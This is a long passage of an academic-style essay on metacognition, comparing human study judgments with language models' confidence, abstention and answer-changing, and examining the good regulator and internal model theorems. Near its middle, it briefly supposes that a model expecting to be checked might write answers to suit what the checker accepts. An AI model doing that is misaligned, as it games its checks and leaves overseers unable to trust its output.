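These results rest on few observations, since each model saw each question only once. Moving the cut-offs by five points also reclassifies nine or ten of the 20 models. Accurate models make few mistakes, which leaves little data on how they handle their wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had by far its best withdraw delta, 93 points, on the 88 questions about executive function. Its accuracy there was 97.7%, so it made only two mistakes. If it had kept one of those two wrong answers, its delta on that task would have dropped to 43 points. Assuming that all five tasks count equally, its average would then have fallen by ten points, and it would have ranked fourth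 instead of first.

The withdraw delta also depends on both the quality of monitoring and the height of the threshold. Kumaran reports the figures needed for the same subtraction on 500 exam questions. GPT-4o abstained on 79% of the questions it had earlier got wrong and 61% of those it had got right, a gap of 18 points. The gap for Gemma 4 was only 8 points (10% and 2%), largely because it rarely abstained. Yet Gemma's abstentions were more concentrated on questions it had got wrong. Those questions made up about 81% of its abstentions but 51% of all questions, whereas the figures for GPT-4o were 74% and 68%.

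### Does blanket confidence mean monitoring without control?

Jon-Paul Cacioli, who wrote the battery, describes blanket confidence as consistent with "monitoring without control". The unresponsive model, which has monitoring without control, would fit this profile, but so would the flat model, which has no monitoring, and the responsive model with a threshold of 50%, which has both. The battery's sample questions attach no reward or penalty to keeping an answer, so each model has to use its own threshold, and the experimenter never changes it.

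Cacioli later reanalysed the same data in *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), borrowing checks that psychologists use to spot uninformative answers on personality tests. One check flags any model that keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers. Cacioli describes this as a near-total failure to *detect* errors, which would be a failure of monitoring rather than control. The same behaviour has therefore received two opposite diagnoses, and the data cannot show which is right.

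Of the five models, only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 80B Think fail the checks. The other three are among 16 models that pass, and in 14 of those 16, decisions to keep an answer correlated significantly with the answer being right. At least one of the three must therefore have been somewhat sensitive to its mistakes, even though it kept nearly all its answers.

Cacioli anticipates the objection that these decisions are trained habits rather than reports of anything internal. He accepts it and says he needs to know only whether the decisions carry information about individual answers. That standard is reasonable for deciding whether to rely on a model's decisions to keep its answers, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what to repair.

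In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash, one of the blanket-confidence models, to rate its chances on 100 difficult problems before and after solving them. The ratings separated its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.82 before and 0.74 after, but they were about 50 points away from its actual accuracy. No model in the study got more than 58% right, so Gemini was almost certainly much too confident. A model that is 99% confident when right and 95% confident when wrong would keep every answer at any ordinary threshold, even with no fault in its control. The problems and prompts differed from the battery's, but the result makes it unlikely that Gemini 3 Flash is equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

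DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91–99% of its answers on the battery's first five tasks, although nearly all its answers on four of those tasks were right. It both withdrew and offered to bet on 37% of its right answers, so its withdrawals can't have come simply from a belief that the answers were wrong.

The same difficulty affects the battery's remaining task, in which models choose what to do before they answer. Answering directly earns full credit if the answer is right, asking for a hint earns at most half, and declining earns a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time, and *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* lists it as monitoring without regulating. But Sonnet scored 0.91 on this task, so it must have been right about nine times in ten. A model should consider a hint only when its chance of being right alone is below 50%, and Sonnet may rarely have been that unsure.

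### Raising the penalty

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the threshold by changing the penalty for wrong answers. They told models that a right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. By the formula above, the best threshold ranges from 9% to 99%.

The models abstained hardly more often as the penalty rose, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% when the penalty was 10 or more. It should have answered only if it was at least 91% confident, but its decisions matched this rule just 26% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference to any model's behaviour. This pattern resembles that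 of the unresponsive model.

When Wang and colleagues applied the rule from outside, using each model's stated confidence, every score improved. GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. They conclude that models often have useful information about their uncertainty and fail to act on it. The improvement is weak evidence that the models have this information. All ten still scored below zero, so refusing every question would have scored higher. The flat model would also have gained from the rule, because its stated confidence of 80% is below the threshold and it would have stopped answering.

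The evidence of a control failure is better, since the models answered when they should have abstained by their own stated estimates. This evidence depends on taking those estimates at face value, and Wang and colleagues point out that a model's real estimate may be different. The result also conflicts with the experiment by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, in which models did abstain more as the threshold rose. The prompt in that experiment stated the threshold as a percentage, but here the models had to work it out from a penalty, so some of them may be able to follow a threshold but not derive one.

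### A decision rule outside the model

Cao and colleagues studied effort instead of abstention. Nine models rated their chances of being right on each of the 100 problems, once before attempting it and again after answering. Cao and colleagues call the later rating a judgment of learning, but in Nelson and Narens's 1990 terms it is retrospective confidence, because it concerns an answer already given. For most models, accuracy rose with both ratings. The length of their reasoning did not vary with confidence in a consistent way. Claude models often wrote less when they were confident, while several open-weight models wrote more.

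This is weaker evidence of missing control than the paper's title suggests. The Claude models wrote less on easy problems and more on doubtful ones, as discrepancy reduction predicts, so they may have been adjusting their effort to some extent. The opposite pattern can also be sensible, according to Metcalfe and Kornell. To show that effort is badly allocated, researchers would need to know where more of it would have helped.

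Cao and colleagues then built a harness that uses the ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rates its chances of solving a problem, attempts it and rates its answer. A classifier outside the model, which the researchers had fitted to Sonnet's ratings and results on the 100 problems, then accepts the answer or triggers another attempt. On a new attempt, Sonnet sees its earlier answers and its reasons for doubting them, but not its earlier reasoning. If there are several attempts, a separate run of the model picks one without seeing the ratings.

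On 1,859 new problems in science, programming and visual reasoning, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%. The average cost per problem also rose, from $0.29 to $0.78, so extra computation explains some of the gain. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because always making four attempts and combining them cost $1.42 per problem and reached only 53.7%.

It is less clear how much the ratings themselves contributed. In a smaller test on 100 problems, the full harness got 47.0% right, while a version that made the same number of extra attempts on randomly chosen problems got 45.7%. The margin of error was about ten points, so that difference could easily be due to chance. The harness did seem to direct its extra attempts to the problems where they were most useful. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on problems where Sonnet's confidence in its first answer was low, and slipped from 67% to 64% where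 it was high.

The model and the harness share control in this system. Sonnet provides the ratings and writes the new attempts, but it doesn't decide when to make them. The researchers fitted the classifier using the correct answers, so it had learned how Sonnet's ratings related to correctness, which Sonnet itself may not have known. When they replaced the classifier with a simple hand-made formula based on the same ratings, accuracy fell to 42.0%, slightly below the 44.0% that Sonnet got in a single attempt. The harness may therefore have made up for weak monitoring as well as missing control.

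Under the relational definition, the combined system can still have a meta level, because the location of its parts doesn't matter. But the gain isn't evidence that Sonnet exercises this control when it works alone.

### One relation without the other

In 1990, Nelson and Narens excluded systems that have only monitoring or only control. The flat model is like the lawn sprinkler, which has control without monitoring, because its confidence would be the same whatever happened while it was answering. The unresponsive model is like the spy, who monitors without controlling. If the battery's label is right, the five blanket-confidence models also monitor without controlling, so they are not metacognitive by Nelson and Narens's criterion.

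In *The Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (2000) includes monitoring in his definition of control, much as Liu and colleagues do. By his definition, a model that withdraws nearly all its answers regardless of how it judges them isn't exercising control.

The responsive model qualifies even at a threshold of 50%, where it never withdraws an answer, because it would withdraw one if its confidence fell low enough, and its confidence depends on how the answering has gone. The students who recalled 49% also qualify, however poor their judgments were, provided that they stopped because they felt sure.

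## The asymmetry between the levels

The students who stopped studying because they felt sure were using a judgment to control their learning. Studying can also shape the judgment. This is compatible with the asymmetry between the levels, because Nelson and Narens never claimed that influence runs only downwards.

Monitoring carries information up from the object level to the meta level, and control carries it down. When a student can't recall the name Ouagadougou, the failure lowers her estimate of how well she knows it, and she may change her study plans for the evening. The levels are asymmetric because the meta level has a model of the object level but, as Nelson and Narens state, the object level has no model of the meta level. The process that failed to find the name therefore doesn't represent her plans or her judgment of how well it is working.

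If two sides model and adjust each other, neither is the meta level. When a buyer and a seller haggle over a car, each guesses the other's limit, and each offer changes what the other side does next. They are at the same level, like the two chairmen in the 1990 chapter. The buyer and seller can't each be "above" the other, because the ordering of levels is transitive and each would then be above himself.

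Whether the levels are asymmetric depends a good deal on how finely one divides the system. A teacher checks a pupil's long division and tells her which problems to redo, while the pupil studies the teacher's moods and acts accordingly. As people, they model each other. But the pupil's long division has no model of the teacher, so the teacher's checking can still be at a meta level relative to it.

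### Judging an item by the effort it took

The main challenge from psychology is about whether the judgment or the action comes first. Most researchers have assumed that people judge how well they know something and then decide what to do about it. Koriat, Ma'ayan and Nussinson (2006), in *The Intricate Relationships Between Monitoring and Control in Metacognition*, argued that the order is often reversed. They drew on the psychologist William James, who asked whether we run from a bear because we are frightened or are frightened because we run.

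The two orders lead to opposite predictions. Extra study time should leave a learner more confident if she studies an item until she feels that she knows it, but less confident if she judges how hard the item is by how long it took.

In the first experiment, 20 students studied 60 pairs of Hebrew words for as long as they liked. After each pair, they estimated their chance of later recalling the second word when shown the first. Their estimates averaged 68% for the pairs they had studied more briefly (about 5 seconds each) and 44% for the rest (about 11 seconds). Study time and estimates were negatively correlated for every student. The students were right to treat longer study as a sign of worse recall, since about four months later they recalled 11% of the briefly studied pairs and 4% of the others.

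The stopping rule from the 1990 chapter doesn't predict this. If students study every pair until it reaches the same norm, they should feel about equally sure of easy and hard pairs when they stop. In a second experiment, students spent 7.0 seconds on hard pairs and 3.8 on easy ones but were still much less sure of the hard ones. The gap was about as large as it was for students who saw every pair for the same length of time.

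Hard pairs might take longer to study and also feel less certain, without the study time affecting the feeling. Koriat and colleagues concede that this is difficult to rule out and that their evidence is mainly correlational. Still, a correlation of −0.24 between study time and judgment remained after they controlled for how difficult other people had rated each pair. When students studied the same list four times, the link between time and judgment grew stronger, while the link between rated difficulty and judgment grew weaker. The link between time and judgment was weaker for students who saw each pair for as long as a partner had chosen to study it (an average gamma of −0.36, against −0.60 for those who set their own pace), as expected if the cue is a person's own effort rather than elapsed time.

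In a later experiment, Koriat and Nussinson changed learners' feeling of effort directly by asking them to adopt a facial expression that creates it. Learners who attributed the effort to the item gave lower judgments of learning, and those who attributed it to their own choice gave higher ones. Koriat describes the experiment in a chapter of Keren and Wu's *The Wiley Blackwell Handbook of Judgment and Decision Making* (2015).

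### When extra time raises confidence

Koriat and colleagues had already found this second pattern by changing the learner's goals. They offered students one point for recalling some pairs and three points for others. The students spent longer on the three-point pairs and felt surer of them, although they recalled 69% of both kinds. Among pairs worth the same number of points, they still felt less sure of the ones they had studied longer, so the same students showed both patterns in one session.

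Time pressure reversed the pattern even among items of equal value. The researchers told students they had 15 minutes for 40 sets of words (there were actually 22) and probably wouldn't finish. The students now spent longer on the easy sets, presumably because they glanced at each set and gave up on those that seemed hopeless. In that case, their judgment of each set determined how much effort they put into it.

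In the last experiment, 46 students chose symbols to complete patterns and rated their confidence in each answer. The results resembled those for the word pairs.

| What the researchers compared | Average judgment, shorter time | Average judgment, longer time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word pairs, no points at stake | 67.6% | 43.9% |
| Word pairs worth one point and three points | 63.0% | 66.9% |
| Word sets of equal value, under time pressure | 26.6% | 49.9% |
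| Pattern puzzles of equal value | 75.8% | 62.5% |
| Pattern puzzles worth one point and five points | 67.0% | 69.9% |

### Whether the loop breaks the framework

A feedback loop fits inside the framework because each step in the loop still has one direction. Suppose a student decides to keep studying a pair and then notices that the studying is going slowly. The decision is control and the noticing is monitoring, and the process of memorising never needs a model of her. Monitoring and control can also alternate. Koriat and colleagues cite evidence that after a quick feeling of knowing starts a search of memory, what the search turns up raises or lowers that feeling.

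The results undermine the common inference that if judgment and effort are correlated, the judgment must have driven the effort. The same caution applies to machines. Cao and colleagues found that Claude models often wrote less when they were confident. A model that rates its answer with its reasoning still in view may be judging the problem by how much it had to write. A rating made before the attempt can't be based on that amount, so it is better evidence that confidence affects effort.

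It is also doubtful that the slow study in the first experiment was control. Koriat and colleagues call such study "data driven", meaning that learners spend as long on an item as it requires. If the item determines the study time, a meta-level instruction does not explain the difference between 5 and 11 seconds, and the learner's judgment only monitors an object-level process. Koriat and colleagues do not settle what makes the learner stop. They suggest that she may stop when she detects no further increase in effort, in which case monitoring would again lead to control.

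In the experiments with points, a student's meta level needs a record of her own decisions as well as a model of her memory. If she has spent a long time on a pair, she must know how much of that time she chose to spend because of the reward, or she will mistake it for a sign that the pair is difficult. The three principles don't mention such a record, but it would belong to the meta level, so the asymmetry remains.

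### Controlling and controlled

Csíkos (2022), in *Metacognitive and Non-Metacognitive Processes in Arithmetic Performance*, asks whether the same process can be both controlling and controlled. In a chain of three or more levels, any process in the middle must be both, as the court of appeal is. The asymmetry rules out only a pair of processes that control each other.

Csíkos is mainly interested in how processes change level as people learn. A new driver may use the rule "mirror, signal, manoeuvre" to direct what she does. Years later she follows the sequence without thinking of the rule, though she can still fall back on it when she is exhausted. Someone watching her pull out of a parking space can't tell whether she is thinking of the rule. Koriat and Helstrup also note that the same type of process may do the basic work on one occasion and supervise it on another.

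Csíkos illustrates how quickly people lose track of levels by quoting a question from James Joyce's *Ulysses* about Bloom's thoughts about Stephen's thoughts about Bloom, and so on. The thoughts form an ordered series because each is about the next, but neither man is at a higher level than the other, since each has a model of the other.

### A model that sees its own answer

In a language model, the same weights produce an answer and a judgment of it. The judgment seems to form towards the end of the answer or just after it. Kumaran and colleagues found that steering Gemma 3 27B's activations at the last token of the answer changed the confidence rating that followed, but steering at the first token had no effect. The judgment comes too late to change that answer, but once the model has written it out, it can affect the next answer.

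A stated answer can also affect later judgments, as Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 12B questions with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3, and measured its confidence by the probabilities it gave to the options. They then asked for a final answer, in a prompt that either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". This experiment wouldn't work with people, because they would remember their first answer. The second prompt also contained advice attributed to another, fictitious model. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank.

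Gemma changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. With blank advice, it never changed a visible answer. Showing Gemma its answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, also tended to keep visible answers.

Some increase in confidence would be reasonable for someone who can't consult all the evidence behind the choice, as in Fleming and Daw's second-order model. But Gemma still had the question and could work out the same probabilities again, so seeing its old answer gave it no new information. With blank advice, its confidence almost exactly matched the researchers' ideal calculation when the answer was hidden, but was 0.21 too high when the answer was visible.

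Kumaran and colleagues checked whether Gemma was just copying the first answer it was shown. They asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these wrong answers, compared with 8.8% of its own, so its final answer still depended on the question. In another experiment, the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model of similar size. The bias disappeared. Gemma changed the first answer 31.3% of the time when that answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible.

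This is an odd way to weigh evidence. Another model might know something that Gemma doesn't, so its answer should count for more than Gemma's own. The difference also depended on what the prompt said about where the answer came from, so it required no privileged access.

In the framework, the first answer is an object-level product that feeds into a later judgment, so the information flows in the direction of monitoring. The students in Koriat and colleagues' study also based their judgments on something they had just done, but their cue was useful because long study predicted poor recall. Showing Gemma its own answer gave it no further information about whether the answer was right.

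The bias may also have inflated the verbal ratings in the abstention experiments, where Kumaran and colleagues displayed the model's choice under the label "Your previous answer". It might help explain why verbal ratings track commitment more than correctness.

### An answering process that weighs its critic

The advice in the changes-of-mind experiment also provides a rough test of whether the object level lacks a model of the meta level. Suppose that the adviser stands in for a checker that comments on Gemma's answers. The prompt stated how accurate the adviser was. If Gemma's confidence in its answer is *p* and an adviser with accuracy *a* disagrees, the answer is still the better bet when

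*p*(1 − *a*) > (1 − *p*)*a*,

which simplifies to *p* > *a*. Gemma should therefore switch only if it is less confident than the adviser is accurate. Kumaran and colleagues estimated where it actually switched when its first answer was hidden.

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence below which Gemma should switch | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
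| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma switched answers much too readily, even on the advice of a model no better than chance. But the point at which it switched rose with the adviser's stated accuracy, so the process that chose the final answer used information about the adviser as well as the advice. An object level in Nelson and Narens's sense would respond only to the advice.

A single number in the prompt is a very simple model of a critic. An answering process might use a more detailed one, because the same weights can also act as the critic. Researchers could test this by telling a model, before it answers, that its checker is strict or lenient, while keeping the question and the reward for a right answer the same. If the answers changed, the answering process would be taking the checker into account.

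### Which part of the asymmetry survives

Shared weights also mean that training a model in one role may change how it performs in the other. Atkinson and colleagues trained a model only to make choices, and its descriptions of the preferences behind those choices became more accurate. Training a model to report its confidence might likewise make its answers more or less accurate. The steering and changes-of-mind experiments don't test this, because they didn't change the weights. A fair test would compare the trained model's accuracy with that of a copy trained for just as long on shuffled confidence ratings. A difference would show that the roles are hard to train separately, but it would not contradict the asymmetry, because the training procedure would have changed the answers without either role needing a model of the other.

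All these results are consistent with the direction of each relation, but partly by definition, since anything that informs the meta level about the object level counts as monitoring. The claim that only the meta level has a model of the other level can turn out to be false. This claim is plausible for a person learning word pairs, because the process that stores a pair has no apparent need to represent her judgment of it. In a language model, it may hold for one task and fail for another. A model that answers a trivia question before any mention of a rating may well have no representation of a judge. A model that predicts its answer will be checked might also predict what the checker will accept and write its answer to suit. If the checker in turn allows for this, each models the other, as the buyer and the seller do, and neither is at a meta level.

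## The dynamic model and how to test for one

The framework needs only one model, the meta level's model of the object level. Nelson and Narens supported this assumption, their Principle 2, with a theorem rather than an experiment. They wrote that Conant and Ashby had demonstrated that a system needs such a model to take a dynamic process from a given state to a goal state. The theorem proves a weaker claim, about a different kind of success than reaching a goal state.

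### What Conant and Ashby proved

By 1970, researchers were modelling systems as different as New York's air traffic and the hormones of pregnant sheep, hoping the models would help control those systems. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, wanted to show that good control requires a model.

They consider a system whose state *S* varies with fixed probabilities, a regulator that takes an action *R*, and an outcome *Z* that depends on both, so that *Z* = ψ(*R*, *S*). The regulator does well if the outcomes vary little. The measure of this is entropy:

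H(*Z*) = −Σ p(*z*) log₂ p(*z*).

Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes spread out.

Suppose a student is revising capital cities. She knows a third of them, partly knows another third, and doesn't know the rest. She can study each one for a long time, briefly, or not at all.

| State of the item (*S*) | After long study | After short study | After no study |
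| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| unknown | known | half-known | unknown |
| half-known | known | known | half-known |
| known | known | known | known |

If she studies the unknown items for a long time, studies the half-known ones briefly and skips the rest, every item ends up known and the entropy is zero. If she instead tosses a coin for each unknown item to choose between long and short study, five-sixths of the items end up known and one-sixth half-known, and the entropy is 0.65 bits. Always choosing long study for the unknown items would lower the entropy, because it moves probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one. The same argument works for any system, so under a policy that minimizes entropy, all the actions the regulator might take in a given state lead to the same outcome.

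She could still toss a coin to choose between long and short study for the half-known items, since either leaves them known. Conant and Ashby count this randomness as unnecessary complexity. Without it, she has exactly one action for each state, *R* = *h*(*S*). Their theorem is that the simplest best regulator is a function from *S* to *R*. They call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping".

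### A model that knows nothing

In the example, six functions bring the entropy to zero. One of them uses a different action for each state, so anyone watching the student could work out how well she knew each item. Another gives every item a long study, and is still a function from *S* to *R* even though it ignores *S*. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a best regulator may always take the same action, and doesn't think it sensible to call such a regulator a model.

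A student who gives everything a long study needs no information about her memory. She is like the lawn sprinkler that Nelson and Narens excluded from their framework, and the theorem they cite in support of Principle 2 would let it in. (She also wastes a lot of time, but the theorem puts no price on actions.)

A regulator can also achieve low entropy without reaching its goal. Harwood borrows the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, where the temperature has very low entropy but is far too hot for people. In some cases, learning less even gives lower entropy. Suppose that the student can't learn 50% of the capitals, already knows 30%, and can either learn the other 20% or leave them. If she learns them, the outcomes split evenly and the entropy is 1 bit. If she leaves them, the split is 70 to 30 and the entropy falls to 0.88 bits, so the best regulator by this measure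 leaves them unlearned. Conant and Ashby mention an alternative definition of success, in which the outcome must fall within a set of good events. That is closer to Nelson and Narens's description, but the theorem doesn't use it.

The last example also bears on whether the model is dynamic. If the hopeless items were the 30% and the known ones the 50%, the best policy would be to learn the rest. Harwood writes that the probabilities of the system's states don't affect which regulator is best. This is true when one outcome can be reached from every state, as in the first example, but not here. Conant and Ashby say that the best mapping will change if the probabilities drift, and they call the result a "time-varying model". But it is the rule for choosing actions that changes, in response to the general mix of items, whereas Principle 2 requires something that changes when the student forgets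 a single item, such as Helsinki.

The theorem doesn't require a simulation either. The student's rule can be a list of three instructions that don't describe how memory works or how studying affects it.

Conant and Ashby's own corollary is that the brain must model its environment, not that it must model itself. One can apply the theorem to a student by letting *S* be the state of her memory and *R* her choice of study time, but this gives her a *self*-model only in the sense that the memory and the choice belong to the same person. The theorem would apply equally to a tutor who chose her study times.

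The proof also assumes that the regulator's action can depend directly on *S*, as if the student always knew the true state of each item. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a regulator could then pass its input through unchanged and count as a model of a very complicated system. He calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. The assumption is also awkward for a theory of monitoring, because it takes perfect monitoring for granted.

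### Whether feedback needs a model

A student usually learns how her studying is going from its results. Conant and Ashby thought that regulating by results was inferior. For example, a cow's brain has a centre that generates heat when the blood cools, but it acts only after the temperature has dropped. The skin senses cold sooner, so when ice-cold air blows past the cow, its blood temperature rises without dropping first. A regulator that responds only to errors can never remove all the variation in outcomes, though Conant and Ashby say their theorem also applies to it.

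Richard Kennaway disagreed in a comment on Harwood's post. A room thermostat senses the room's temperature, which is the outcome *Z*, and has no information about the weather outside. The theorem's diagram cannot represent this feedback loop. Other commenters replied that one can divide time into steps, so that each reading is the outcome of the previous step. Kennaway answered that precise temperature controllers need only a thermometer and well-chosen settings, and show no sign of a model of the walls or the weather.

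Control theorists would find a model even there. A standard controller keeps a running total of its past errors. Once the room reaches the right temperature, the error is zero and the total stops changing, which holds the heating at the level the room needs. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) gives this running total as a familiar example of an internal model. The total models the target, which is constant here.

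The general principle applies to moving targets. For example, a drummer playing along with a recording that repeats long, long, short corrects herself only when she hears that she has drifted. While she is in time, she hears no error to correct, so she can stay in time only if she keeps the pattern in her head.

Wonham's proof makes this exact for a system with a finite number of states. Let *x* be the joint state of the drummer and the recording, α the rule that moves everything forward one step, and γ(*x*) the drummer's part of the state. If nothing outside her affects her while she is in time, her part must follow some rule of its own, α_C, and

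α_C(γ(*x*)) = γ(α(*x*)).

Advancing the whole system and then looking at the drummer gives the same result as looking at the drummer and then advancing her by her own rule. Wonham also assumes that the sequence of her states is enough to identify the point in the pattern. If she were in the same state on both long beats, she would go through the same states after each, and nobody could tell the beats apart by watching her. So she must be in a different state on each beat, and her three states form a working copy of the pattern.

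This is a simulation in a real sense, and it changes over time, so it is much closer to Principle 2 than anything in Conant and Ashby. But the proof forces the drummer to carry a copy by cutting her off from information whenever she is succeeding. In Nelson and Narens's framework, monitoring continues while things are going well, and a meta level that keeps receiving reports about the object level has less need to simulate it. (Wonham also derives the cut-off from a different requirement, that perfect tracking survive a wide range of changes to the system. Nobody would say that of human study habits.)

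Another limit of the principle is that the copy is of the outside world. Wonham leaves learning and adaptation as open problems and says the result captures only a primitive intelligence. *The Internal Model Principle*, an online explanation of the proof, notes that if the difference between two states of the world never matters to the controller, relabelling them as one state can satisfy the assumption about identifying states. The controller's model then distinguishes only the states that its own behaviour distinguishes.

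### Models that an observer supplies

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note, as John Baez and Wentworth had before them, that Conant and Ashby's theorem covers only regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. Their own theorem covers all regulators, but to get there they give up the idea that the model is a property of the regulator alone.

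Take an agent with internal state *x* in an environment with state *y*. It is a good regulator if there is some set *K* of combined states that are all acceptable and that the pair, once in, will never leave. An observer can then treat the agent in state *x* as believing that the environment is in one of the states

*B*(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) is in *K*}.

If a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C, an observer might interpret "heater on" as a belief that the temperature is in the lower part of that range. Virgo and colleagues prove that these attributed beliefs always change consistently as the agent acts and senses, as a person's would if she ruled out possibilities and sometimes forgot a detail. Every good regulator therefore has a model, in the sense that an observer can interpret it as having one.

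A doorstop also qualifies, but it has only one internal state, so the belief attributed to it about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial interpretation and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as evidence comes in. They don't offer a measure of how trivial a model is, which a test for Principle 2 would need.

An animal that keeps its own body temperature steady is a good regulator of itself, but their theorem also, oddly, attributes to it a model of its environment. To get a model of the object level, one has to draw the boundary inside the animal, treating the meta level as the agent and the object level as its environment. The theorem allows any boundary, so it gives no reason to think that the animal has two levels.

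Recent theorems about AI agents give a stricter way to find models. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. An experimenter can extract this model by giving the agent many goals and recording what it does. The better the agent, or the longer the plans it can carry out, the more accurate the extracted model has to be. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to environments that the agent can't fully observe and shows that less capable agents are enough. In the 2025 paper, the extracted model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* measures how much planning the goals require. In the 2026 paper, it shrinks in proportion to log *n*/*n*. For *n* = 100, ignoring constants,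 that is 0.10 against about 0.05.

These proofs recover the rules by which the environment changes. Principle 2 also requires a representation of the object level's current state, one that changes whenever the object level does. An agent could have the rules without this representation, just as a traveller could have a perfect map of the London Underground without knowing which station she is at. The environment in these theorems is also outside the agent. One could include the agent's own memory in it and set goals that depend on what the agent will remember, but then the result would hold only for agents that were already good at achieving such goals.

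### The repair that comes closest

Wentworth's repair starts by giving the regulator evidence about the system instead of the system's true state. When the evidence leaves the state uncertain, the best policy depends only on each state's probability given that evidence. Wentworth proved this for a regulator that maximises its expected score but was unsure whether it also held for entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) later extended the entropy version to regulators with imperfect knowledge.

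This is still a claim about behaviour, that the regulator acts as if it had worked out the probabilities first. A large lookup table could do the same. To make the regulator represent the probabilities internally, Wentworth adds a delay and a bottleneck. The regulator gets some evidence, chooses what to keep, and only later learns what it has to decide.

A student who practises on Monday for a test on Friday is in this position. Suppose she keeps a short note about each capital, and the examiner announces the penalty for wrong answers on Friday. If she knows in advance that the penalty will equal the reward, she should answer whenever her chance of being right is above 50%, so she need only write "answer" or "leave blank". If the penalty could be anything, that is not enough. With a penalty of twice the reward, the threshold is 67%, so she should answer an item on which her chance is 70%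 but not one on which it is 60%. For any two different chances, there is some penalty at which she should answer with the higher chance but not the lower, so she has to write down the chance itself. She doesn't need to write anything more, so if two quite different practice sessions both leave her at 60%, the shortest adequate note is the same for both.

Under these conditions, the note must be equivalent to the probability of each state given the evidence. The theorem thus yields something like the meta level's model, because the note is about the object level, comes from monitoring it, changes with the evidence and serves to guide control. The note isn't a simulation, since it records the object level's likely current state but not how memory works. However, Nelson and Narens offered simulation only as an example.

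The conditions are demanding, though. The regulator must make optimal decisions, storage must be scarce enough to rule out keeping everything, and the later decisions must be varied enough that every difference in probability matters. People and language models don't decide optimally. A language model also has little need to summarise while it writes, because it can look back at the whole text and its earlier activations. The confidence signal that Kumaran and colleagues found at the line break resembles the student's note, but no theorem shows that it had to be there. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a given system satisfies Principle 2.

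### Three grades of self-knowledge

An experiment needs to distinguish a dynamic model from simpler mechanisms that produce similar confidence ratings. The simplest is a *difficulty estimate*, a fixed sense of how hard questions of a certain kind are. *Stored self-knowledge* consists of lasting facts about oneself, such as being weak on African capitals. Only a *running estimate*, which changes as the current attempt proceeds, fits Principle 2.

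| Grade | What it should manage | What would fail the same test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difficulty estimate | More confidence on easy questions than on hard ones | The same confidence in everything |
| Stored self-knowledge | Predicting where one's own results differ from other people's | A difficulty estimate |
| Running estimate | Telling good attempts from bad ones at the same question | Stored self-knowledge |

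To test for stored self-knowledge, an experimenter could take two students with the same total score, one strong on Africa and the other on Asia, and look only at the questions that just one of them gets right. A table of question difficulty gives both students the same forecast, so it can't predict which one will succeed. If each student's own forecasts are higher on the questions she gets right, they contain information the table lacks. This is a fairer test than asking whether people predict better than the table overall, which they did not in the 1986 comparison.

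The usual statistics make the test for a running estimate easy to miss. Suppose a language model tries two questions ten times each. It gets the first right eight times and always states 80% confidence, and it gets the second right twice and always states 20%.

Its calibration is perfect. The AUROC comes from comparing each of its ten right answers with each of its ten wrong ones. In 64 of the 100 pairs the right answer has the higher confidence, in 4 it has the lower, and 32 are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.80 overall, but it is only 0.5 within each question, where the model's confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

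Published figures are often in this range. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report an AUROC of 0.778 for GPT-3.5 on a multiple-choice test, using the probabilities it gave to the options. Either stored information about each question or a running estimate could produce that figure. To tell them apart, researchers would have to have the model answer each question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and calculate the AUROC separately for each question.

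A model could do well on that test without tracking how its attempts went. If one attempt ends in "Helsinki" and another in "Turku", the model can prefer the first just by checking the answers against the question. Gemma can do this, since it could reject wrong answers that researchers had planted. A stricter test would compare attempts that reach the *same* answer by different routes, such as one that went smoothly and one that got there after two false starts and a guess. If the second kind is wrong more often and the model is less confident in it, its confidence estimate depends on how the attempt went.

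### Where language models stand

The reviews disagree about how well models assess themselves, and they even cite the same researchers for different conclusions. Steyvers and Peters cite Cash and colleagues (2024) for the finding that people and language models can be about equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, though both are overconfident. Liu and colleagues list work by Cash and colleagues among studies concluding that models are still far from making effective confidence judgments. Either way, an overall measure of discrimination can't show which grade of self-knowledge a model has.

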